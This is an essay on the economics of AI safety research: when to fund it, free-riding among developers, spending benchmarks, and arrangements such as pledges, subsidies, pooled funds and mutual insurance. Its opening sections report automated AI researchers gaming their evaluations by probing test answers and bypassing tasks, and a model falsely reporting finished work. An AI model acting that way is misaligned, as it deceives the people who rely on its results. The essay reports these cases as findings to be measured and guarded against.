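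By 2025, AI systems were already doing parts of safety research, such as running Petri's audits. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere let them run whole projects. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

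Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, but another of their methods worked only on mathematics. When the team tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's own production training, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

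The automated researchers also cheated in ways nobody on the team had expected. Some worked out the correct test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On the programming tasks, some ran the code to see whether it worked, which bypassed the problem they were supposed to solve.

A broader experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and leaks of private information. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each on a small model for about half an hour, and sharing the results. The best methods also reduced the problem on a test the copies had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

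For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the automated methods, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of about 150 attempts, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest.

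An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that automated researchers closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success) of the gap to a perfect score. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%.

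An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computing power for training, while human researchers were paid $150 an hour. If an hour of each were worth the same, the price of research would have fallen to about 0.03 of the human price, and at that level strategic waiting hardly matters. But this applies only to problems with good automatic tests, and only if somebody can trust the results.

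### The case for waiting

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the main considerations in a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Someone who spends a decade on a distant risk may later find that it was the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or that others would have solved the problem anyway. Ord calls this nearsightedness and thinks specific research done now could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later. In the two-period example, that would mean a price of 0.1 or less tomorrow.

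Automation strengthens this argument because AI may later redo with little effort what people struggle to do now. New kinds of models may make some of today's methods obsolete. Researchers can also sometimes rely on others who will do the work for their own reasons. For instance, *“Endgame safety” for AGI* suggests that a safety researcher who needs an answer to a question about AI capabilities should work on something else until a capability researcher publishes it.

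Ord argues that some work should not wait. Work that changes the direction of a field, trains people or attracts more of them is worth more when done early, because the benefits last longer or compound. Ord suggests such work could plausibly be ten times as valuable now as later. On this view, early funding should go more to safety infrastructure and people than to particular findings.

### The case for starting early

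Some research takes calendar time no matter how many researchers work on it. Ord compares it to a skyscraper, where builders have to finish each floor before starting the next. Thousands of automated researchers can try many ideas at once, but when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, they still have to run them in order. Ord is least certain about this argument, because business examples suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most.

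Automated research may run into the same limit. Chen and colleagues could have automated researchers try many methods because each took half an hour to train. In the earlier version of their paper, they warn that more serious failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities.

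Later research also builds on earlier research. All ten problems already had public tests, which people had built and paid for. Existing papers helped too. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, though they ran each version only once. Starting from fresh human ideas made no difference, so the useful human contribution may have been the work that was already published.

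*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a post on LessWrong, contrasts two views of how safety research done now affects research done later with AI. On the additive view, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, so whatever people do now leaves less for AI to do later. On the multiplicative view, people will direct and judge the research AI does, so they will get more out of AI the better they understand the field. One commenter replies that better methods for supervising AI would help more than expertise in a particular problem, because everyone could use those methods.

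The two-period example is additive. Suppose instead that each unit bought today also makes all of tomorrow's research 2.5% cheaper. The developers then buy a larger stock tomorrow, and the extra gain to each of them, about 0.167, is just enough to cancel strategic waiting. Today's stock returns to about 1.78, but the efficient stock rises much more. A planner who expects to buy 128 units tomorrow would save 0.8 on them, more than an early unit's net cost of 0.75, so the early unit would be worth buying even if it brought no benefit today. If the multiplicative view is right, developers would do more early research but could be even further from the efficient level.

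People must also be able to check what AI produces. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about questions that have no clear test and on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as whether we can learn anything about a much stronger model from an experiment on a weak one. AI systems trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Several papers can also seem to give independent reasons to trust a model when they all rest on the same wrong assumption. In many sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in AI safety they might come to light only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

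Bowkis and colleagues expect these problems even from AI systems that are not trying to sabotage the research. Current systems already misreport their work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible programming tasks in 29% of cases. Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 2.4% of their 1,601 automated attempts, but they knew what a correct result would look like.

Checking is still quick for some problems. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the automated methods than they would have spent inventing them. They expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck. For harder problems, checking could make up most of the cost. If AI does the research for 0.03 per unit and people need another 0.22 to check it, each unit of knowledge costs 0.25 tomorrow, and strategic waiting is again substantial. People need years of experience to do that checking,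 and they may not get it if everyone stops doing research in the meantime.

### Preparing for an early deadline

Cheaper research later is no help if the danger comes first. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares an extra unit of safety work for a world in which human-level AI arrives by 2035 with one for a world in which it arrives between 2035 and 2085. When nobody knows even roughly how hard a problem is, doubling the total work adds about the same chance of success each time. A single unit therefore adds less when others do more work before the deadline. The value of a unit for the early world relative to one for the late world is the product of three ratios:

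- how likely the early world is compared with the late one,
- how useful today's work would be in the early world compared with the late one,
- how much work the late world's problem will receive in total compared with the early one's.

The median estimates from a few of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work for the early world was about three times as valuable, even though that world was much less likely. Automated research would raise the third ratio, because a late world would have far more of it. The first ratio has probably risen too, given developers' current timetables.

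That calculation assumes that today's work doesn't change how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tries the opposite assumption, in which a 1% increase in work so far raises all later totals by 1%. This makes work for the late world about 1.5 times as valuable. Dynamic free-riding would be a third case, in which others do less. If we assume that they offset 44% of a unit in the late world, as in the earlier three-developer example, and have no time to offset anything in the early one, the ratio would rise from 3.3 to 5.9.

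Ord later added Cotton-Barratt's argument to the essay as a major reason for early research. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a more recent paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, models the best spending schedule for philanthropic funders and concludes that they should probably be spending more now. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters even more for the whole portfolio of work than for any one person's plans.

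### Contributors with different patience

Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, shows that the outcome changes a great deal when some funders care more about the distant future than others. In the simplest cases, patient funders spend nothing early on and impatient ones spend nothing later. The impatient funders also gain what Trammell calls a first-mover advantage.

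In an invented example, two funders have fixed budgets for safety research. An impatient funder has $15 million and a patient one has $5 million. The benefit in each of two periods grows with the logarithm of total spending in that period. The patient funder weighs both periods equally, while the impatient one gives the second period half as much weight. If it were the only funder, the impatient one would spend $10 million now and $5 million later.

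The patient funder wants total spending to be equal in both periods, so it saves its whole $5 million. The impatient funder responds by spending $13.3 million now and saving only $1.7 million. Total spending is then $13.3 million now and $6.7 million later, which is exactly the split the impatient funder prefers. The patient funder's saving has displaced two thirds of what the impatient funder would otherwise have saved.

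Here free-riding increases early research and reduces later research, whereas in the two-period example it reduced early research. The results differ because these funders cannot keep the money for themselves and decide only when to spend it. A patient philanthropist who saves for the time when AI makes research cheap may therefore encourage others to spend sooner. Trammell still considers patience worthwhile, particularly for a small patient funder among large impatient ones.

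Patience has a different effect on projects that pay off only on completion. *Heterogeneity, impatience, and dynamic private provision of a discrete public good* finds that if the difference in patience is large enough, impatient contributors contribute less when others contribute more, while patient ones still contribute more. Adding patient contributors then makes the impatient ones free-ride more.

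### Is anyone cutting research for this reason?

There seems to be no direct evidence that a company or funder has cut present safety research because it expects cheaper research later. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* opens with a remark its author occasionally hears, that most of the relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time" and that present work is marginal. But this remark doesn't show that anyone has cut a budget, or whether people who are waiting do so efficiently or strategically.

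OpenAI's record is only weak evidence that companies delay safety research because they expect it to get cheaper, though it is the case that most suggests this. According to press reports that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, the company never gave its now disbanded Superalignment team the 20% of computing power it had promised. They do not attribute this to waiting. Automating alignment research, which was meant to make it cheaper, was central to the team's plan, so OpenAI would have had a reason to keep funding that work if it expected to rely on cheap research later.

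Other evidence weakly suggests that expecting cheaper safety research later does not reduce research now. The combined number of safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind grew in 2025 as automation came closer, though they might have published even more without that prospect. Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising directions than researchers, and that they want automation to free people for vaguer problems that need human judgment. That would change which research people do now without necessarily reducing the amount.

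Comparing shared and private research could help separate the two kinds of waiting. A developer that keeps its findings private gets all the savings from its early work, so it has no strategic reason to wait. If developers postponed similar research more when they planned to publish it than when they planned to keep it private, strategic waiting would be a plausible explanation. This test would need data on unpublished research, which companies rarely disclose.

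## How far is present spending from the efficient level?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios considered. The main calculation gives no weight to future generations, so the result doesn't depend on how much they should count.

### The value of avoiding a small risk

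American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%, though nobody knows whether that was the right amount.

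No amount of money is likely to remove the whole risk, so the model also needs an assumption about how effective spending is. In the baseline, the risk of extinction after ten years is 1% if nobody spends anything, and half of that risk cannot be removed at any price. Spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable part, which lowers the total risk to 0.75%, and spending another year's GDP removes half of the removable risk that remains. Under these assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

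| Change from the baseline | Recommended spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable, instead of 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
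| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of values, including risks from 0% to 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, typically because the risk was low and spending was ineffective.

That leaves fewer than 2% of runs between zero and 1% of GDP, so the model's optimum is almost never a small programme. With the other parameters at their baseline values, its formula gives zero spending for any risk below about 0.24%, but 1% of GDP at a risk of 0.26%. This follows from assuming that the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the hundredth. If the best few projects are far better than the rest, a small programme could be worthwhile in many of the cases where the model's optimum is zero.

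### A problem with the percentages

The recommended amounts look too high by the paper's own arithmetic. Spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 per person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. Yet the model's recommended spending over the decade is more than one and a half years' GDP. This appears to be because the model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as only one year's.

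With a ten-year period, correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Spending is then worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%, and at Jones's baseline of 1% the best amount is zero. By a rough calculation, some spending would still be worthwhile in only about 15% of the simulation runs.

The case for large spending still holds if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In the corrected model, optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk.

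The calculation also counts only American lives, although extinction would kill everyone. World income is nearly four times American income. If other countries value their safety in proportion to their income, American spending is worthwhile for the world when the risk is above about 0.6%. At a 1% risk, the best amount for the world would then be 5% to 6% of American GDP, but an American government that counted only its own citizens would spend nothing, which is static free-riding between countries.

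Whether present budgets are too small depends more on what the next billion dollars would achieve than on what the next trillion would. If we count only Americans, an extra $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 3 in 10 million. Jones's baseline implies a reduction of about 1 in 10 million. Nobody has measured the real effect, and people disagree even about whether spending lowers the risk or raises it. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* notes that many people trying to reduce AI risk accuse one another of increasing it.

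Other benchmarks avoid some of these problems but have their own. Jones, in slides from August 2025, calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, even at risk estimates near the bottom of the expert range. But that figure is the value of removing the risk with certainty, which no research programme can promise.

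### What society spends now

Foundations publish the clearest figures. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled from public information, lists about $550 million in grants for 2025 and forecasts about $1.8 billion for 2026. Some money may be counted twice because funders also give to one another. The bulletin estimates that the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave $400 million in 2025, while Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field. The funder expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, not counting its biosecurity grants.

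The definition of AI safety can change these totals a great deal. The bulletin projects $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes the programme behind that figure as covering engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to help defend critical services against cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). Counting that commitment as AI safety would raise the foundations' 2026 total by more than half, but little of the money would produce knowledge about how to make AI systems safe.

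The British government gives its AI Security Institute £66 million a year, or about $89 million. The money pays for testing and advice to ministers as well as research.

Spending by AI companies is the largest unknown. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's reported costs for 2025 as $34 billion, without a separate figure for safety. Gan's 5% safety share is an assumption about computing power. A low estimate of safety spending is $170 million, based on the 85 technical safety staff that *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together, and an assumed cost of $2 million each, including computing power. A high estimate is $5.1 billion, which assumes that each of the three companies had costs as large as OpenAI's and spent 5% of them on safety.

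The same analysis counts about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 others, mostly in policy and advocacy. It covers only the staff of organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many academics who do similar work elsewhere. It also lists 50 technical staff at the AI Security Institute, which reports more than 100. Other errors make the count too high. The table lists Apart Research twice, and it credits a Cambridge centre with 25 people, though a member of the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

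Publication counts are harder to compare with a benchmark in dollars. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published 38 papers on extreme risks in 2025, a count that excludes most research on everyday reliability. The share of AI papers that concern safety also depends on whether reliability research is counted as safety research.

### How large is the gap?

Spending by the foundations, the British institute and the three companies adds up to between $0.8 billion and $5.7 billion for 2025. This leaves out other governments, universities and smaller developers. Gilson (2026), in an interview with Jones, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

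| Benchmark | Amount per year | Multiple of 2025 spending |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected model, 1% risk, American lives only | 0 | No shortfall |
| A third of 1% of GDP | $100 billion | 17 to 130 |
| 1% of GDP | $310 billion | 54 to 410 |
| Average of Jones's simulations | $2.5 trillion | 440 to 3,300 |
| Corrected model, 5% risk, American lives only | $2.6 trillion | 450 to 3,400 |

If the 1% benchmark is right, spending in 2025 was too low by a factor of roughly 50 to 400. The forum post's estimate of "more than 3 OOMs", a factor of over 1,000, depends on both one of the trillion-dollar benchmarks and a low estimate of company spending. The expected growth in foundation grants for 2026, about $1.2 billion, barely changes the comparison.

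A benchmark based on companies' own budgets gives a much smaller gap. Gan cites Bengio and colleagues, who called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. According to one laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that were research and development, a third would be about 24% of its computing power, or about five times the 5% that Gan assumes.

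### What could explain a gap

Static free-riding can also produce a large gap between present and efficient spending, so such a gap is not evidence of dynamic free-riding in particular. In the first static example, three developers supplied only a ninth of the efficient stock. Whether there is a gap also depends on the estimated risk, and someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% would find none.

A shortage of people would also keep spending low. If spending were 1% of GDP, each of the 1,100 people in the headcount would have a budget of about $280 million a year. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own main limit is staff time. The efficient amount this year may therefore be far less than it would be after a decade of training researchers.

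Another explanation is competition between laboratories, which Jones described to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory reasons that its rivals will race whatever it does, and that it may be safer than they are. Competition would mainly reduce safety work that has no private return.

### Testing for a reaction

A distinctive prediction of dynamic free-riding is that actors will cut their own contributions after someone else unexpectedly adds to the shared stock. In the three-developer example with linear strategies, each developer contributed 0.08 units less per year for every extra unit in the stock. If an outsider unexpectedly gave one unit, the three together would contribute about 0.2 units less in the first year and 0.62 less in total over the long run. Developers committed to fixed plans would not respond to the gift, and disbelief in the risk would not by itself give anyone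 a reason to cut contributions after it.

If nobody cuts back, dynamic free-riding is unlikely to explain much of the gap. A cut would be weaker evidence in its favor, because actors in the static game also offset a contribution if they learn of it before choosing their own. Showing the dynamic effect would also require evidence that contributors hold back in advance because they expect others to cut back. The comparison of shared and private research suggested earlier might provide that evidence.

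The release of the testing toolkit Inspect in May 2024 may be the most useful event to study, because a free tool adds to the stock without hiring staff away from other organisations. A study could compare safety spending before and after the release at organisations that were building similar software and at organisations working on, say, interpretability. It could also check whether total safety spending fell at Apollo Research, which switched to Inspect.

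A large grant is easier to date, but its effect on other funders is harder to interpret. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, in its largest AI safety grant so far. Geoffrey Irving, whom the AI Security Institute lists as its chief scientist, leads Resolution. New organisations recruit from the same small pool of researchers as existing ones, so staff numbers elsewhere could fall even if nobody is free-riding. A test for free-riding should therefore measure other funders' budgets for similar research and check whether those funders knew about the grant beforehand.

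The effect of Britain's latest increase on other contributors' spending would be hard to isolate. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an additional £120 million ($161 million) for the AI Security Institute, announced on 23 October 2026. Eight days earlier, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) had reported a five-year pledge of computing power. Both pledges also followed security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that gave everyone a reason to spend more. If the example's 20% offset applied to money, other contributors would together cut their spending by about $32 million in the first year, which would be hard to detect when Coefficient Giving alone committed $352 million in August.

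A funder's response to expected contributions can also be informative. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Strategic waiting would lead a funder to spend less before that money arrives. Coefficient Giving says it is spending more, partly because organisations need time to grow before they can use new money well. It also cites the possibility that transformative AI will arrive soon, and this is one funder's account of its own motives. Still, the account suggests that early and late contributions can be complements, at least when the early ones build organisations.

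The randomised Wikipedia experiment by Hinnosaar and colleagues is a good model for a cleaner test. A safety funder could take proposals for shared tools that it considers equally good, draw lots to decide which to fund, and then track whether developers and other funders spend less in the areas the winning proposals cover.

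## What arrangements would reduce dynamic free-riding?

If developers could fix their safety budgets permanently, nobody would respond to a larger stock by contributing less. Dynamic free-riding would disappear, but static free-riding would remain. In the earlier three-developer example with linear strategies, permanent pledges raise the stock from 12.8 to 14.3, still short of the efficient 15.8.

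### Pledges that expire

Real pledges expire after a few years, and the developers then look at the stock before deciding what to pledge next. The table extends Fershtman and Nitzan's game to this case, using the same invented values. All three developers renew at the same time, and each fixes a schedule of contributions for the whole period.

| Length of each pledge | Average stock | Shortfall |
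|---|---|---|
| None (constant adjustment) | 12.8 | 19% |
| 1 year | 13.0 | 18% |
| 5 years | 13.6 | 14% |
| 10 years | 13.9 | 12% |
| Permanent | 14.3 | 9.5% |

One-year budgets barely reduce the dynamic shortfall, while five-year pledges remove about half of it. Under a five-year pledge, each developer starts by contributing at a rate of 0.79 and plans to slow to 0.53 by the end, because whatever it adds just before the renewal will lead the others to pledge less in the next round.

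A pledge by one developer achieves much less than a joint one. If one developer promises an extra unit a year forever and the other two remain free to react, the stock eventually rises by 1.8 units, compared with 6.7 if they did not react. If two developers each pledge 0.71 a year, as they would if all three made permanent pledges, the third chooses the same amount without a pledge. But the two would be tempted to pledge less, because the third would make up two thirds of any cut.

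A fixed budget can't be adjusted if an approach fails or automated research becomes cheap. However, a pledge can depend on outside events and still prevent dynamic free-riding, as long as it doesn't depend on how much the others have contributed. Enforcement is a harder problem. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could make it keep its reported promise of computing power to the Superalignment team.

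### Subsidies

A government subsidy for each developer's safety costs can remove the static shortfall too. If the three developers have committed to their plans, the subsidy should cover two thirds of those costs. Each developer then pays a third of the cost of its work and gets a third of the benefit, so it chooses the efficient amount at every moment. For n developers the share is (n − 1)/n, so the government needs to know only the number of developers to set it.

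If developers react to the stock, a two-thirds subsidy brings it only to 14.6, and reaching 15.8 takes a 93% subsidy. One reason the subsidy has to be so high is that cheaper contributions also make developers cut back more sharply as the stock grows. The right subsidy now depends on the depreciation rate, the discount rate and how fast returns diminish, which is the complication Yanase found. If returns diminish half as fast, for instance, the right subsidy falls to 89%. Long pledges would therefore make subsidies cheaper and easier to set.

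A government would also have to decide what counts as safety research. At a subsidy of 93%, a developer would gain a lot by relabelling ordinary product work.

### Punishing those who stop paying

Developers might also keep contributing because they expect the others to retaliate if they stop. *A folk theorem for dynamic games* (Gaitsgory and Nitzan, 1994) extended this idea from repeated games to games in which a stock changes over time. Players who are patient enough can sustain high contributions if everyone expects deviations to be punished.

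Battaglini and colleagues prove that this can support the efficient path when contributions are reversible. Suppose the group in their three-player laboratory game has built the efficient stock of 576. A member who leaves it alone gets 96 tokens a round from it, for an expected total of 384 when each further round happens with probability 0.75. A member who cheats withdraws an equal share, 192 tokens, at once. In the next round everyone drains the stock to 7, the level it would have without cooperation. The cheat gets a third of what they drain and ends up with an expected total of about 397, slightly more than from leaving the stock alone.

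A player therefore gains slightly by cheating at a stock of 576, and this threat can sustain at most the stock of 520 mentioned earlier. If players were slightly more patient, the threat would sustain the efficient stock. With a 0.8 probability of another round, for example, the efficient stock would be 900, and no player would gain by cheating.

When contributions are irreversible, members can punish one another only by ceasing to contribute, and this threat weakens as the group nears its goal. The last unit needed to reach 576 costs its contributor 1 token and returns only 0.33 to them over the rest of the game. No contributions remain after it, so a member who withholds it can't be punished. If the last units won't be contributed, members also have less to lose by withholding earlier ones. Battaglini and colleagues rely on a general proof by Matthews (2013) that no equilibrium of such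 a game is efficient, however patient the players are.

The stock in that game never depreciates, but safety infrastructure does. Suppose again that three developers have a discount factor of 0.95, that the stock loses a tenth of its value each year, and that they maintain it at the efficient level of 428. Each must contribute 14.3 a year to upkeep. A developer that keeps contributing gets a present value of 542. If it stops, and the others then stop too until the stock has fallen to the stand-alone level of 48, it gets at most about 460. The threat to stop contributing works here because the stock always needs more upkeep, which the others can withhold. Punishment is therefore more promising for test suites than for theorems, although nobody can withdraw either one.

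Developers who punish a free-rider would be tempted to forgive it, because the punishment hurts them too. They could avoid this by denying the free-rider access to new versions of a shared tool, which would do the others little harm. The tool would then be a club good, and its safety benefits would no longer reach everyone.

### Agreements that run out too soon

Frequent negotiation can discourage investment even among actors who keep every promise. Suppose three developers agree each year on how to divide shared safety testing. One of them could build a system that costs 6 and would save 12 on next year's tests. At the next negotiation, the others would ask it to do more of the testing because its testing would now be cheaper. If they split the saving equally, the developer keeps 4 after spending 6, so it doesn't build the system. Economists call this a hold-up problem. If they had already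 fixed everyone's share of next year's testing, the developer would have kept all 12.

*Climate Contracts* (Harstad, 2012) analyses this problem for climate treaties. Countries can negotiate over emissions but not over their investments in green technology, and they invest too little when a treaty is short or about to expire. A short treaty can leave them worse off than no treaty. Harstad proposes making short treaties more demanding, and long ones stricter towards the end, so that countries still need the technology. For AI safety, the equivalent of green technology would be trained staff and testing systems, which are harder for outsiders to verify than a published result.

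Longer agreements therefore help by delaying when the others can react to the stock and by letting developers keep the returns on their own investments.

The hold-up problem can also have the unexpected benefit of encouraging countries to join a treaty. In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) let countries choose whether to join. If a treaty could cover everything, including investments, most countries would stay out and free-ride. If it cannot cover investments, a large group of members signs a long treaty to avoid hold-up, while a small group signs a short one and waits for others to join. A country then has a reason to join if staying out would lead the remaining members to sign a short treaty instead of a long one.

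Partners in a joint project also have to agree on when it is finished. In the model of Bowen and colleagues, the more efficient partner wants a smaller project. If the same is true of AI developers, the one with the best engineers may be the first to call a shared set of safety tests complete. The partners can avoid that dispute by fixing the scope in a binding agreement at the start. If they can't make one, the group may be better off letting the less efficient partner decide, according to the published version of the paper (2019).

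### Pooled research funds

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its AI Safety Fund pays directly for independent safety research (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Such a fund commits members' contributions in advance only if they have already paid or signed an agreement to pay later. If they decide each year how much to give, they can still adjust their contributions in response to what the fund has already achieved.

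Members might also take their payments out of their own safety budgets, but a fund that is large compared with those budgets would still add to the stock. A fund for independent research may support work members would not have done themselves.

The harder problem is getting everyone to join. In the static example, if all three developers pay 3 each into a fund, they build the efficient stock of 9 and each has a net gain of 3. If one stays out, the other two do best by paying 2 each for a stock of 4. They then gain 2 each, while the outsider gains 4 without paying, so each developer would prefer to be the outsider.

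An all-or-nothing clause, under which nobody contributes unless everyone does, would solve this if it were credible, as in Admati and Perry's subscription game. But if one party refused, the other two would rather go ahead without it than fall back to the self-interested stock of 1. Battaglini and Harstad's argument suggests a more believable threat. If the two signed only a short agreement and built a stock below 2.25, the outsider would gain less than 3 by staying out and would do better to join.

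### Joint research and competition law

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They shared the results but did not commit to any future work. Sharing alone makes the existing stock of knowledge more useful, but it also makes it easier for each developer to rely on the others' work. A joint research venture could do more to reduce free-riding if its contract fixed what each partner must contribute for several years.

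American competition law treats these arrangements differently from an agreement to slow down. The Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually condemn deals to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without looking at their benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits against harm to competition. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees that research joint ventures are judged by the rule of reason. Partners who notify the government can also limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages.

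Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover joint work on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and the exchange of technical benchmarks. It protects those who make or perform a contract, which is useful here because a contract would also commit the partners to contribute. But the Act excludes restrictions on output, so it would probably not protect an agreement to pause development.

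Cooperation that is probably legal can still look too risky to companies. The two federal competition agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The old guidelines gave joint research some protection if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it, but Felstead doubts that this would help the leading AI companies. Felstead suggests new guidelines or an exemption for sharing information about risks, modelled on a 2015 law on cyber threats. Companies could also ask the Justice Department to say in advance, in a business review letter, how it might respond to a proposed venture. None of the agencies' guidance would stop private plaintiffs from suing.

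In 2026 AI companies went much further and asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senators tried to attach an antitrust exemption for AI to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

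The main objection is that companies could use safety as an excuse to protect themselves from competition. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) pointed to a long history of industries doing so. Most of the experts opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies.

Developers may not need an antitrust exemption to produce safety knowledge together. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the dispute suggests. A contract that sets a minimum for joint safety research does not restrict output, so courts would probably judge it by its effects if it leaves prices and release dates alone. An exemption matters much more for the agreements on speed supported by models of AI races.

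### A mutual insurer

Trout proposes that governments require the few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally with a single mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Insurers in other industries have paid for safety research and shared the results, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims. The mutual would fund research from premiums that developers had to pay as long as the requirement lasted. Its research budget could still fall as safety improved, but if the developers left all the research to the mutual, it would have no strategic reason to hold back.

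How much research the mutual paid for would depend on how much of the loss it covered. In the static example, suppose that half of the three developers' combined gain from safety comes from avoiding losses that the mutual would have to pay. The mutual would then build a stock of 2.25, compared with 1 when developers act alone and 9 at the efficient level, and the developers would contribute nothing. If it bore a third of the losses or less, it would add nothing to the total. The arrangement is weakest for the largest catastrophes, because a mutual cannot lose more than its capital and no insurer would be left to pay claims after an extinction.

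Trout answers the possible objection that nobody knows how to price such rare accidents by citing cases in which insurers have had to price nuclear accidents, pandemics and terrorism. Insured companies may take less care, but insurers can limit this by leaving part of each loss with the developer, charging riskier developers more or refusing to cover them. Insurers have not always done so, and some have charged too little to win customers, which is one reason to have a single insurer. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through an insurer that only they own.

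### The White House Accord

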